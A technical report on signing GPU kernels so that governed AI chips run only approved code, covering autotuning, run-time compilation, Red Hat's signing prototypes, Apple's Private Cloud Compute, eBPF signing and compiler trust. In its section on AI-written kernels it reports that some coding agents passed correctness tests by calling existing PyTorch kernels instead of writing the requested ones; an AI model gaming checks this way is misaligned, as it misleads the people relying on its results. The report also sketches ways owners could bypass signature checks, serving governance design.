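TorchInductor may delay its final choice of kernel. It can keep several of the fastest Triton candidates, fuse the operations that follow the matrix multiplication into each, and time the fused versions too.

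One measurement is not enough to choose a kernel reliably. NVIDIA's *Autotuning with the DSL* recommends running each candidate 5 to 10 times to warm up the GPU, then timing it 100 to 1,000 times with the GPU's clock speed fixed and outliers removed. A kernel may therefore run a thousand times before the autotuner rejects it.

*(prototype) GPU Quantization with TorchAO* (HDCharles, 2024) gives a complete log for one block of Segment Anything, an image model from Meta, on an NVIDIA A100. A block is one of the repeated units in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. TorchInductor ran eight searches, each for a matrix multiplication of a particular size, with 17 to 20 candidates in each. It considered 154 candidates in total and selected one from each search.

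If the GPU accepted only signed kernels, TorchInductor could not time the other 146 unless they were signed too. Exempting tuning from this rule would leave a large gap, because a kernel being timed can do the same work as one in normal use. A user's post on PyTorch's developer forum, *Questions about Inductor code generation for gemm on Nvidia device*, reports a search in which all 12 candidates carried out the whole multiplication on full-size inputs. An owner could present forbidden work as a long series of tests, and the chip would have no simple way to distinguish it from real tuning.

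AMD's *Offline autotune configs* warns that a candidate kernel can launch successfully and still compute the wrong answer. In its example, the tuning program fills the output with invalid values before running a candidate and checks the numbers afterwards. An approver who signed every candidate would therefore have to either sign some faulty kernels or first test them all on the same type of GPU.

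### Candidate counts in TorchInductor and Helion

Helion, a newer language from the PyTorch project, depends more heavily on autotuning. A programmer writes a short kernel and leaves choices such as tile sizes, loop order and memory access pattern to the autotuner. PyTorch's *Accelerating Autotuning in Helion with Bayesian Optimization* gives a figure of more than eight quadrillion possible configurations for a simple layer normalization kernel. Each configuration corresponds to a different Triton kernel, and the autotuner can test only a tiny fraction of them.

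PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds* compares two ways to choose that fraction. Helion's standard method trains a small statistical model during the search to predict which configurations will be fast. In the newer method, a large language model suggests configurations based on the kernel and the results so far. The test covered 11 kernels at three sizes each on an NVIDIA B200. The table gives the geometric means for these 33 cases, along with PyTorch's figures for ResNet-18, an image-recognition model, and figures from HDCharles's log and the earlier Helion post.

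| Autotuner | What it tuned | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchInductor, max-autotune | Eight matrix multiplications in one transformer block | 154 in total | 10.6 seconds, excluding most compilation |
| TorchInductor, max-autotune | One convolution in ResNet-18 | 7 | 0.65 seconds, excluding compilation |
| Helion, typical session in the earlier post | One kernel | Thousands | Over 10 minutes, or hours for complex kernels |
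| Helion, standard method in the later test | One kernel at one size | About 546 | 261 seconds |
| Helion, language model | One kernel at one size | About 55 | 39 seconds |

At 546 candidates per case, the standard method would have tested at least 18,000 configurations to choose one for each of the 33 cases. The language model reduced this number about tenfold and found kernels that were almost as fast on average. Fewer kernels would then need signing, but a language model may suggest different configurations each time, so the approver could not easily list them in advance.

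Other methods use calculation to avoid some of the tests. TorchInductor can use CuteDSL, an NVIDIA kernel language whose library may offer hundreds of suitable configurations for one multiplication. A mathematical model of the GPU ranks them, and by default TorchInductor compiles and times only the best five.

Many production systems avoid run-time tuning. PyTorch's *Portable Paged Attention in Helion* explains that the developers of vLLM's Triton attention kernel found that Triton's autotuner had severe limitations in production, so they choose settings with simple fixed rules. Helion (2026), a conference presentation, recommends tuning once before deployment and shipping the winning configuration. A production chip would then need to accept only the winning kernel, but the developers would still need another chip to run the candidates.

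### Why identical machines can choose different kernels

In one of HDCharles's eight searches, three candidates tied for first place at 0.5437 milliseconds. In another, a new Triton kernel took 12.5501 milliseconds and PyTorch's existing library kernel took 12.5573, a difference of less than 0.1%. A slight change in temperature or in other activity on the machine could have reversed that result.

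According to OpenXLA's *Autotuning and Heuristics*, noisy timings can lead the autotuner to make different choices in different runs, which may change a program's numerical results. The results can change because computers round after each addition, and kernels with different tile sizes may add numbers in a different order. TorchInductor turns off some of its autotuning when a user asks for repeatable results.

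Two honest customers with the same GPU, software and model may therefore need signatures on different kernels. If an approver ran the search in a laboratory and signed only the winner, a customer's machine might choose the runner-up. Saving the result of one search and reusing it everywhere would avoid the problem.

### Libraries that compile their own kernels

A program can compile kernels at run time even if its author never uses `torch.compile` or Triton, because some libraries do it themselves. DeepGEMM, a library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that provides matrix multiplications and other operations for large language models, compiles all of its kernels at run time. DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for exchanging data between GPUs, does the same, so a rule that covered only arithmetic kernels would miss some of the kernels DeepSeek's software compiles.

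According to *Installation*, the basic package of FlashInfer, a library for running language models, compiles or downloads each kernel when a program first needs it. Two optional packages contain ready-made kernels for the supported GPUs. An approver could sign those files, but they cover most of the kernels, not all. FlashInfer's older documentation states that the library would compile any missing kernel at run time, even if the user had chosen the precompiled version. On a chip that accepted only signed kernels, a program could run normally until it needed a missing kernel.

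NVIDIA's own libraries also compile some kernels at run time. NVIDIA's *JIT Compilation* lists one type of search that is compiled this way in cuVS, a library for finding similar items in large datasets. NVIDIA's *Just-In-Time (JIT) Compilation in cuEST* describes a scientific library that recently switched some routines from precompiled kernels to ones it specializes on first use. The CUDA 12 version of cuEST still runs the precompiled kernels, so NVIDIA already has compiled files for cuEST that an approver could sign.

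### Kernels that AI systems write

An autotuner picks settings for a kernel that someone has already designed, but AI systems can now write, test and revise the kernel itself. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that Meta uses in production to do this. Meta ranks advertisements with more than 1,500 models, which run on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own chips. An expert might need two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one type of chip, while the system takes hours.

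In one test, KernelEvolve wrote kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on three types of hardware, and all 480 passed the correctness tests. In production, its kernels were up to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions they replaced.

In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues found weaker results for general-purpose coding agents. They built a test from workloads run on more than 10,000 AI chips at Alibaba and gave it to six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None matched Alibaba's existing kernels on the typical operation, although Opus 4.7 came within about 1%. Some agents passed the correctness tests largely by calling existing PyTorch kernels instead of writing their own.

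When Yang and colleagues gave an agent a library of expert knowledge and a more structured process, it wrote attention kernels that ran faster than Alibaba's hand-tuned ones. Newer models have since replaced the six in the test, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

In a 2026 contest to write kernels for NVIDIA's B200, Shui, Ma and colleagues entered kernels written by two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. The kernels performed better when experts had suggested directions and supplied good reference code than when the agents worked on their own (*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, 2026).

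AI-written kernels need not be hard to sign if a company creates them during development and deploys them weeks later, because an approver then has a finished file to examine. The number of attempts is a bigger difficulty, because the AI agent has to run each kernel it tries on a chip to measure its speed. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) comes with an archive of 12,388 different kernels that language models wrote, each with a measured running time. Many attempts also fail, and 257 of the 683 failures that Yang and colleagues recorded were kernels that ran normally but returned wrong values.

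These systems also encourage developers to use more specialized kernels. *Kernel Forge* (2026) describes a tool that records which operations a PyTorch model performs and with what inputs, then has an agent write CUDA kernels for those cases. A company that once shared a general kernel across many models could use a separate one for each. *FastKernels* (2026) found that many kernels that do well in isolated tests become slower or fail in real serving software, so kernels may need further revision after an agent finishes them.

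### How many different kernels there are

No published study appears to count how many different machine-code kernels run in one model or across all of one company's chips, but several related figures indicate the scale.

The PyTorch change *Log individual Triton kernel compilation times to dynamo_compile* logs only the 25 slowest times because there are "potentially thousands" of them. Meta's code contains more than 8,000 Triton kernels, according to KernelEvolve. Each may compile to several versions for different inputs and chips.

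After selecting common cases and merging similar ones, Yang and colleagues identified 30 operations and 440 combinations of operation and array size in Alibaba's work. The number of kernels can differ, because one kernel can serve many sizes and one operation can use several.

Five of the 30 operations accounted for about 64% of the group's GPU time. An approver could therefore cover much of a stable service with a short list, but a job stops if even a rarely used kernel is missing from it.

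The transformer block in HDCharles's log allows a rough count. The dimensions of all eight matrix multiplications depend on the batch size, which was 16. Running the block with three batch sizes, two number formats and two types of GPU would make 12 combinations. If the compiler treats every size as fixed and each combination has 154 candidates, as in the log, autotuning would test 12 × 154 = 1,848 candidates and select 12 × 8 = 96 winners.

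Making the batch size dynamic would leave four combinations, with 616 candidates and 32 winners. These totals cover only the matrix multiplications. The block also needs kernels for steps such as normalization, and Triton may compile several versions of each. HDCharles then converted the block's matrix multiplications to use 8-bit integers, and TorchInductor began a new set of searches.

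## Signing finished kernels and refusing to compile at run time

In the rough count for one transformer block, autotuning tests 1,848 kernels but keeps only 96. In the simplest form of kernel signing, only the kernels that are kept need signatures. Developers compile and tune their kernels before deployment, an approver signs the finished machine code, and the production chips run only that signed code.

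### Why finished machine code is attractive to sign

A signature on a finished kernel is quick to check, because most of the work is hashing the file, and one processor core can hash hundreds of megabytes per second. The check can happen once, when a program loads the kernel, even if the program then launches it thousands of times. The check is the same whether the kernel came from a programmer, an autotuner or an AI agent.

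The approver can also test exactly what customers will run. If a compiler bug makes a kernel return wrong values, the faulty instructions are already in the file, so the approver may catch them in testing. The customer's machine needs no compiler, so the approver does not have to trust one there.

This approach suits companies that run the same models for weeks at a time. Red Hat's *What GPU kernels mean for your distributed inference* (Nar and Royer, 2026) describes how the company packages vLLM for them in a container image, which bundles a program with the software it depends on. The image includes a fixed set of precompiled kernels, such as the attention kernel FlashAttention. Red Hat compiles them from source code it controls and signs the whole image. Every copy of the service then starts with the same kernels, even on machines with no internet connection.

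Nar and Royer contrast this with the Kernel Hub, a service from the AI company Hugging Face. A program that uses the Hub downloads precompiled kernels when it first needs them. A security scanner that examines the container image beforehand would approve it without checking those kernels. A signature on the image likewise covers only what is in the image, not what the program later downloads or compiles.

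Red Hat recommends the Hub for experiments and fixed images for production. It has a financial interest in this advice because it sells the fixed images. Still, an approver could separate experiments from production in the same way and apply strict signing only to production chips.

Even a fixed image may not contain every kernel a service needs, because vLLM also uses Triton and `torch.compile`, which compile kernels at run time. In early 2026, Red Hat described two prototypes for handling these kernels.

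### Triton Cache Extensions

Triton Cache Extensions (TCE) lets Triton load kernels from a signed copy of its cache. Triton offers few places to add a signature check, but users can replace the module that looks up saved kernels. TCE supplies a replacement that searches several caches in order, and an administrator can require signatures for only some of them.

Red Hat demonstrates TCE with a vector addition on an AMD GPU. With the testing it recommends for production, the workflow is as follows:

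1. Run the program at small scale with an empty cache, so that Triton compiles the kernels it needs.
2. Test the compiled kernels.
3. Copy them to a separate cache. A script updates the index with the new file locations and signs every file with a private key.
4. Deploy the signed cache, and give TCE its location and the matching public key.
5. Run the program. Triton finds the signed copy, TCE checks the signatures, and the kernel runs without being compiled again.

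Red Hat then replaced one of the signed files with 4,096 bytes of random data. The next run stopped with the error "Invalid signature". The file had contained the kernel's assembly code, a readable version of the instructions, rather than the machine code that the GPU loads. TCE still rejected it because TCE checks every file in the index.

In the demonstration, Triton created three folders of compiled code, and Red Hat signed only the one containing the kernel. It left out the other two, which contain code such as the host code that loads and launches the kernel, because Triton loads that code differently.

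Triton loads the machine code after TCE's check, so someone who swapped the file in between could also run an unsigned kernel. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but the machine's owner could do it deliberately.

A bigger limitation is that TCE works poorly with PyTorch and vLLM, which keep Triton's compiled kernels in their own caches. TCE can check a kernel when either program first calls Triton, but the program later loads it from its own cache without a check. Many large jobs use Triton only through such programs, so TCE would miss most of their kernel loads.

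The file locations in Triton's index also prevent TCE from signing kernels during compilation. A different file format might solve that problem. The problem matters less to an approver who wants to test each kernel before signing it, since testing requires a separate step anyway.

### Model Cache Vault and GPU Kernel Manager

Red Hat's other prototype, Model Cache Vault (MCV), packages a whole cache so that it can be signed as a unit. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) explains that MCV puts the kernels that Triton or vLLM has compiled into a container image, which companies can store and distribute with the tools they already use for other software. Labels on the image record the type of GPU, and MCV compares them with a machine's GPUs before unpacking the kernels there.

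Developers can sign the image with Cosign, a tool from the open-source Sigstore project. In Red Hat's example, Cosign creates a temporary key and asks the developer to log in through GitHub, Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to the developer's account. Cosign then records the signature in a public log from which nobody can remove it.

With this method, the developer does not have to protect a private key for years. A machine that verifies the image must be configured with the accounts to trust. The log could also be useful for governance, because an approver could not approve a kernel in secret if chips accepted only signatures that appeared in the log.

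Red Hat tested MCV with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on a machine with two AMD GPUs. Without a saved cache, vLLM took 112 seconds to start. With a cache that MCV had unpacked beforehand, it took just over 62 seconds, about 45% less. vLLM started faster because it skipped compilation, so an unsigned cache would have been just as fast.

The signature protects the kernels only until MCV unpacks them. After that they are ordinary cache files, which Triton loads without checking. TCE's signatures stay with the individual files, so a company could sign its kernels with TCE and use MCV to deliver them.

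GPU Kernel Manager (GKM) automates the delivery for Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines. According to the project's page, *GPU-kernel-manager-operator*, a developer packages the cache as an image with MCV, and GKM downloads it and unpacks it into storage that the service can read. The machine must have the same GPU as the one that produced the cache. Signing is optional, though the project recommends it for production, and GKM can verify signatures with another tool, Kyverno. Red Hat engineers planned to demonstrate how to sign, verify and load such images in a session at PyTorch Conference (2026).

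Red Hat built these tools so that companies could protect and speed up their own services. Controlling what a chip's owner may run would be a new use for them.

### What happens when a kernel is missing

Red Hat's demonstration sets TCE's `fallback` option to true, so if Triton can't find a kernel in the signed cache, it compiles one, saves it in the ordinary cache and runs it without a signature. TCE therefore rejects an altered kernel but allows Triton to replace a missing one.

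Someone could run an unapproved kernel without forging a signature by editing the Python source of the vector addition so that it multiplied instead. Triton would find no signed copy of the edited kernel, so it would compile the kernel as usual.

The table shows what happens in each case, assuming that a missing kernel causes an error when the fallback is off.

| Kernel | Fallback on | Fallback off |
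|---|---|---|
| Signed and unaltered | Runs | Runs |
| Signed, then altered | Error | Error |
| Missing from the signed cache | Triton compiles it and runs it unsigned | Error |
| Passed directly to the driver by another program | Runs | Runs |

With the fallback on, the signatures guard against corruption but don't limit which kernels the chip can run. Protection against corruption is useful to a company whose job runs for weeks on many machines, and Red Hat presents it as one of the tool's main benefits. Turning the fallback off makes the signed cache a complete list of the kernels that Triton may load, and TCE becomes an admission check for programs that rely on Triton's cache.

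Red Hat has a good reason to allow compilation at run time. It explains that if nobody has prepared a cache for a particular GPU, the service can still start, only more slowly, whereas a system that relied on ahead-of-time compilation would "simply fail". That failure is a serious drawback for a company trying to keep a service running, but it is what an approver's check is meant to cause.

Turning off the fallback would not be enough, because users control whether TCE runs at all. It is turned on by two environment variables, and a user who leaves them unset gets ordinary Triton. A program can also bypass Triton and give the driver a cubin directly, as the last row of the table shows. An admission check for the whole chip would have to be in the driver or on the GPU itself, where every kernel has to pass through it.

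### Exporting kernels ahead of time

A strict check is practical only if developers can produce every kernel the program needs in advance. A small trial run finds only the kernels it uses, and an unusual input in production may need another. Ahead-of-time export tools reduce this risk by making developers state which inputs the program must handle.

PyTorch can compile a model ahead of time in two steps. The function `torch.export` records the model as a single graph, then AOTInductor, the ahead-of-time version of TorchInductor, compiles the graph into a package that can run without Python. On an NVIDIA GPU, the package includes compiled host code and cubins for the Triton kernels, and any autotuning happens before deployment. The package may also call kernels in PyTorch's or NVIDIA's libraries, so an approver would have to sign those too.

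The developer supplies example inputs and declares which sizes may vary. For Jain's small model, which normalizes an array and adds two numbers, the developer could allow 2 to 1,024 rows but fix the number of columns at eight. The package would then accept 16 rows but not nine columns. A researcher who changed the layer setting `eps` would need a new package and new signatures.

Export also restricts how developers write their programs. `torch.export` needs one graph for the whole model, so developers would have to remove or move outside the model any operation that splits the graph, such as saving an intermediate result to disk.

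JAX's export function takes similar information: the shapes of the arrays, with symbols for sizes that may vary, and the kinds of hardware the program should support. But it produces StableHLO, which XLA still has to compile into machine code on the computer that loads it. An approver who wanted finished code would have to sign JAX's saved compiled programs instead.

NVIDIA's cuTile requires more detail because it exports individual kernels. NVIDIA calls the description of a kernel's inputs its signature, which is unrelated to a digital signature. For each array, the developer must give the data type and number of dimensions, and state whether it may overlap another array in memory. To export a cubin, the developer must also name the target GPU.

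Developers can make further promises, for example that an array's address will always be a multiple of 16. By default, cuTile assumes nothing about alignment, so an approver could ask for one general version of the vector addition instead of several specialized ones, though it might run more slowly. A developer who wants both generality and speed can put several versions in the same file.

As with alignment, breaking a promise about overlap can make a validly signed kernel return wrong answers. If a developer promises that the output of the vector addition will never overlap its inputs, the compiler may reorder the kernel's memory reads and writes. If a program later stores the sum over part of an input, the kernel could overwrite numbers it has not yet read.

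### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, is an AI service whose servers run only signed code. It handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for those devices to process. The original servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system based on iOS and macOS.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a server can run only code in its trust cache, a collection of approved code that Apple has signed for that particular server. A security processor called the Secure Enclave loads the trust cache, and nobody can change or add to it while the server is running, so the server has no way to run code that is missing from it. Apple also left out the remote shells and debugging tools that administrators normally use to investigate server problems.

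Apple states that the trust cache "ensures that JIT mappings cannot be created". A JIT mapping is an area of memory where a program can write new instructions and then execute them, so blocking these mappings prevents anyone from compiling or injecting new code at run time.

Users' devices also check which software a server is running. Apple records the hash of each software release in a public log and publishes the compiled software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, an iPhone compares the server's attestation with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

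These checks identify the software but do not show that it behaves well. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a simplified model of PCC with two approved photo-processing programs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 KB of data from which Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct a small copy of the picture.

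Outsiders also have difficulty telling what the compiled software does. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that researchers cannot rebuild Apple's programs from source to confirm that the two match. Apple's published source code included a signature check on one type of access token, but the servers still accepted a token after Dittmar and colleagues erased its signature. An approver who reviewed source code but signed a compiled kernel could miss a similar difference.

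Apple's post does not discuss GPU kernels separately, and the ban on JIT mappings may not cover them. A JIT mapping contains CPU instructions, whereas the CPU handles newly compiled GPU code as ordinary data. Ordinary iPhone apps cannot create JIT mappings either, yet they can compile GPU code at run time. According to Apple's documentation for Metal, its GPU programming system, developers normally distribute GPU code in an intermediate representation, which the app then has to compile for the device's GPU.

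Developers can avoid this by shipping binary archives, which contain finished machine code for particular GPUs. In a 2020 presentation, Apple said that an archive created on one device works on another only if both have the same GPU and the same build of the operating system. Otherwise, Metal compiles the code at run time. PCC could easily meet this condition because Apple controls its servers' hardware and software. Apple's broad statement about preventing run-time compilation suggests that PCC's GPU code is also compiled in advance, but does not confirm it.

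PCC can be this strict because its users send requests, not programs. Apple decides which models and software the servers run, so it can prepare the code before each release. A cloud company that rents GPUs to researchers doesn't know what programs they will write.

In June 2026, Apple announced it was extending PCC to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple will keep running its own servers alongside them. This arrangement is closer to what governance would require, because Google operates the machines but Apple decides what software they may run. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices will trust only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and that the public can inspect all the software, from firmware to applications.

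The announcement does not repeat the ban on run-time compilation. On Linux, NVIDIA's driver keeps its PTX compiler in a separate library file, so Apple could leave that file out of the approved software. If Apple includes it, the attestation could confirm that the server has the approved compiler but would not list the kernels the compiler later produces.

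## Signing the intermediate representation and trusting the compiler that finishes it

An approver who trusts the compiler can sign a program once, in a portable form, and let the approved compiler specialize it for each chip, without needing a list of the kernels it produces. A customer could then upgrade a driver, buy a new type of GPU or rerun the autotuner without asking for new signatures. However, the admission check must establish that the approved compiler made the machine code from the signed program.

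### One signature, two binaries

In StableHLO, the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes one operation:

```
func.func @main(%a: tensor<4096x4096xbf16>, %b: tensor<4096x4096xbf16>)
    -> tensor<4096x4096xbf16> {
  %c = stablehlo.dot_general %a, %b, contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
      : (tensor<4096x4096xbf16>, tensor<4096x4096xbf16>) -> tensor<4096x4096xbf16>
  return %c : tensor<4096x4096xbf16>
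}
```

The program gives the matrices' sizes and number format (bf16, a 16-bit type) but no tile size. On one machine, XLA's autotuner might choose tiles of 128 × 128 and split the result into 1,024 blocks. On another it might choose 128 × 64, which makes 2,048 blocks and different machine code. An approver who signed cubins would have to sign both versions, whereas one signature on the StableHLO covers both. That signature also covers the candidates that the autotuner times and rejects, so the autotuner could run on a chip that enforced signatures.

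A signature on Tile IR covers fewer versions of a kernel, because the bytecode records the shape of every tile as part of its data type. NVIDIA's example kernel that prints 128 numbers uses the type `tile<128xf32>`, and a version with tiles of 64 numbers would be a different file and need its own signature. But according to NVIDIA's *Stability*, one bytecode file compiles for every supported architecture, and the list now runs from the A100 to the B200. An approver could sign the 128 × 128 version once, and the compiler would produce separate cubins for the A100, H100 and B200.

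### Five forms an approver could sign

| Signed form | Stability promise | What a reviewer can read | What the compiler decides later |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch exported graph | Weak | The model's operations and the array sizes it accepts | Fusion, tile sizes, choice of library kernels |
| StableHLO | Five years backward, two years forward | Operations on whole arrays, usually of fixed size | Fusion, tile sizes, choice of library kernels |
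| Triton source | No comparable promise | The programmer's algorithm | Block size, number of warps, specialization for data types and alignment |
| Tile IR bytecode | New drivers read all older versions | Operations on tiles, including tile shapes | Division of work among threads, use of memory and matrix circuits |
| PTX | New drivers read older versions | Each thread's instructions | Physical registers, order of instructions |

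Higher in the table, each signature covers more binaries, but the approver has to trust more of the compiler.

OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility* makes the most specific promise. A program saved by one version of StableHLO keeps its meaning in versions up to five years newer, and in versions up to two years older unless it uses features they lack. The promise applies only to files in a format called a portable artifact, not to readable text like the example above. An approver would therefore read the text but sign the artifact, and would need a trustworthy tool to convert one to the other. The promise does not cover numerical accuracy.

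NVIDIA makes a similar exception for Tile IR. It does not guarantee identical results when the compiler version or the GPU changes, because the compiler may add numbers in a different order or at a different precision. If the file, the GPU model and the compiler version stay the same, matrix multiplications give the same result on every run. An approver who tested a kernel on a B200 could repeat the test exactly on another B200 with the same software, but would have to accept small differences on an H100.

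NVIDIA's *Binary Format* lists human inspection among the bytecode's design goals. A file can include a debug section that links each instruction to a line of the original source, though developers may leave it empty in released software. An approver could require developers to fill it in, but would still have to confirm that the links were accurate.

PTX has a long record of compatibility, but some instructions exist only in PTX written for a single architecture. The H100's fastest matrix instructions are among them, and PTX that contains them does not run on later GPUs. An approver who signed PTX that uses such instructions for speed would often have to sign a new version for the next GPU generation.

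Triton's own intermediate representations would be a poor choice for signing. Triton builds them with MLIR, an LLVM framework in which each compiler defines its own set of operations, called a dialect. LLVM's developers do not plan to ever break MLIR's bytecode format, but *Document the stability and versioning aspect of the Bytecode* notes that this assumes the dialects do not change, and Triton's change between releases. The Python source lasts longer, but the signature would have to cover every function and constant that the kernel uses. PyTorch has warned that newer versions may be unable to load exported graphs saved by older ones.

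### When the compiler writes the program too

With `torch.compile`, TorchInductor writes new Triton kernels while the job is running, so the approver would have to sign the model graph, near the top of the table. This adds TorchInductor to the compilers that must be trusted, which already include Triton, LLVM and NVIDIA's ptxas.

An approver can also learn more about a job from a graph than from a single kernel. A graph of a complete training step includes the calculation of gradients and the update to the model's weights, so a reviewer could often distinguish it from a graph used only to answer questions. However, researchers would need a new signature each time they edited a layer.

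The approver could instead sign TorchInductor, the kernel generator, and accept any kernel it generated. Researchers could then change their models freely. But PyTorch can express almost any AI computation, so the signature would no longer limit which programs ran. It would still exclude machine code produced by other means, and the approver could require a version of TorchInductor that added operation counters to every kernel or rejected certain operations.

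### What makes a compiler trusted

The approver first has to fix the exact version of every component in the chain, along with the settings that affect its output. A typical PyTorch job would need approved versions of PyTorch, Triton and NVIDIA's tools. That list is much shorter than a list of the kernels they produce, but each update would need a new review.

The compiler also has to run where the owner cannot interfere with it. On an ordinary host, the owner can edit a program's memory, or set TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE and supply a replacement for any stage of compilation. A TEE could isolate the compiler and produce evidence of what it did.

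Finally, nobody must be able to replace the machine code between compilation and loading. Triton's cache does not meet this requirement because Triton does not check the contents of saved files. The compiler in the driver can meet it more easily because it can compile a kernel and load it directly, leaving no editable file in between if the compute cache is off or protected. The driver or the GPU would also have to reject cubins from any other source, which NVIDIA's driver does not do today.

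### Signed eBPF programs in Linux

Linux developers have already built a signing scheme for eBPF programs, which change as they load. Administrators add these small programs to a running Linux system, for example to filter network traffic. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* explains why a developer cannot sign the final instructions. Linux assigns new identifiers to the program's data tables, called maps, on every run. The libbpf library adjusts the program to match the data layout of the installed Linux version, and references to Linux functions become addresses or identifiers specific to that machine.

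The solution was to sign the software that makes these changes. The developer's tools produce a small eBPF program, called a loader, and a map. The loader's instructions are the same on every machine, and the map contains the real program and the changes it needs. Linux verifies the signature, then the loader makes the changes and loads the result, which is itself unsigned. For a GPU, the loader corresponds to the compiler, the map's contents to the signed IR, and the result to the cubin.

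Developers argued for over a year about who should check the map. In KP Singh's design, which entered Linux 6.18 in 2025, the signature covered only the loader. The loader contained a hash of the map and checked the map against that hash when it ran. Blaise Boscaccy, a Microsoft developer, wanted Linux itself to check both the loader and the map.

*BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025) describes the dispute. Singh argued that the two approaches were equivalent because a trusted loader would refuse a map that did not match. Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain eBPF, compared the loader to a self-extracting zip archive, where the signature covers the archive and the extracted files need no signatures of their own.

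James Bottomley disagreed because Linux security modules, which let administrators enforce their own rules, decided whether to allow the loader before it had compared the hash. A module could therefore record a successful check on a program that the loader then rejected.

Boscaccy put the stricter check into a new security module called Hornet. In *Reintroduce Hornet LSM*, Boscaccy (2026) added that Linux might reuse an old hash of a map that had since changed, and the loader could then accept altered data. Paul Moore, who maintains the security-module framework, defended Hornet in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6* (2026). Under Singh's design, a company that received a loader as a finished binary had to work out for itself whether the loader's check was correct, and Moore thought this was too much to ask of administrators.

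Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, refused to accept Hornet in June 2026. In *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, Torvalds (2026) admitted he was not competent to judge between the two designs and deferred to the eBPF maintainers, who objected that Hornet interfered with eBPF's internals. He also saw no point in telling a security module whether a signature was valid, since Linux would not load a program whose signature had failed.

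A month later, the eBPF developers adopted Hornet's main idea but not Hornet itself. In *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, Daniel Borkmann (2026) described Singh's chain of hashes as sound but acknowledged the recurring objection that Linux never checked the map itself. In Borkmann's version, Linux joins the map's contents to the loader's instructions and verifies one signature over both before any security module decides. The loader no longer contains any checking code. A maintainer applied the final version to eBPF's development tree on 8 July, according to the notice for *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026).

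Borkmann's design also prevents anyone from swapping the map after Linux checks it. Before verification, the user's software must freeze the map, which blocks further changes from outside the loader, and tie it to one loader's hash. Linux then gives the loader the same in-memory map it verified, instead of looking the map up again. If the loader tries to use a map that the signature does not cover, Linux rejects it. A GPU driver would need to protect the signed IR in a similar way until the compiler reads it, and do the same for the finished machine code.

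The dispute bears on where to check signatures for GPU kernels. If Triton, XLA and every other compiler did its own checking, an approver would have to inspect the checking code in each one. A single check in the driver or on the GPU would avoid that.

The precedent is weaker in other ways. An eBPF loader makes a few well-defined changes to a program, while a GPU compiler rewrites all of it. After the loader's changes, Linux also checks the eBPF program's safety with a component called the verifier, and the documentation stresses that a signature establishes origin and integrity but not safety. NVIDIA's driver has no equivalent check on what a cubin will do. Linux still loads unsigned eBPF programs unless a security module forbids it, and the machine's administrator chooses the modules. No published proposal appears to apply the scheme to AI chips.

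### Compilers that insert hidden code

Signing a compiler does not help if the compiler is already compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how hard this can be to detect in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker adds code to a C compiler that recognises the Unix login program and inserts a secret password when compiling it.
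2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions when compiling that.
3. The attacker compiles this altered compiler, then deletes the additions from the source.

Although the source is now clean, the compiler binary is still compromised, and anyone who uses it to rebuild the compiler from that source gets another compromised compiler. On a governed chip, such a compiler could detect the code that counts a training run's operations and leave it out. The signed IR would still include the counter, so a reviewer who read it would find nothing wrong.

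David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose an approver has the source of compiler A and a suspect binary that A supposedly produced by compiling its own source. The approver compiles the source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result should behave like A, although its bytes will differ because B generates different machine code. The approver then compiles A's source again with this new compiler. If the source matches the suspect binary, the output should be identical to that binary, byte for byte. An attacker could escape detection only by also compromising B in a compatible way.

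The method requires the source code and a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. LLVM and Triton are open source, but ptxas is not, so only NVIDIA or someone else with access to its source could try the method on it. Because ptxas does not compile itself, hidden code would more likely come from the C++ compiler NVIDIA used to build it. An approver with the source could build ptxas with two unrelated C++ compilers and check that both copies produced identical cubins from a large set of PTX files. Matching output would be good evidence against hidden code, but the check would miss an attack triggered by a file outside the set.

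### Ordinary compiler errors

Wheeler's method shows that a compiler matches its source, but the source may contain mistakes. In *Many-Core Compiler Fuzzing* (2015), Lidbury, Lascu and colleagues generated random programs in OpenCL, a language for GPUs and other processors, and compared the results from 21 combinations of device and compiler. They found a significant number of errors in commercial compilers. The higher stages have errors too. Liu and colleagues used NNSmith, a tool they described in 2023 that generates random neural networks, to find 72 new bugs across PyTorch and three systems that compile or run AI models.

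Developers have fixed many of these bugs, and the counts do not show how often a compiler makes mistakes on ordinary work. But even a rare error can matter to an approver. A kernel might pass every test with one tile size and return wrong values with another that the autotuner chooses on a customer's machine. The owner could also search for such errors and submit a program that looks harmless but compiles into something else.

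### How far proofs reach

CompCert, a C compiler for CPUs rather than GPUs, shows that much stronger assurance is possible. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that the machine code CompCert produces behaves as the source program specifies. In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found a few in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not then cover, but testing for about six years of processor time revealed no wrong code from the verified parts.

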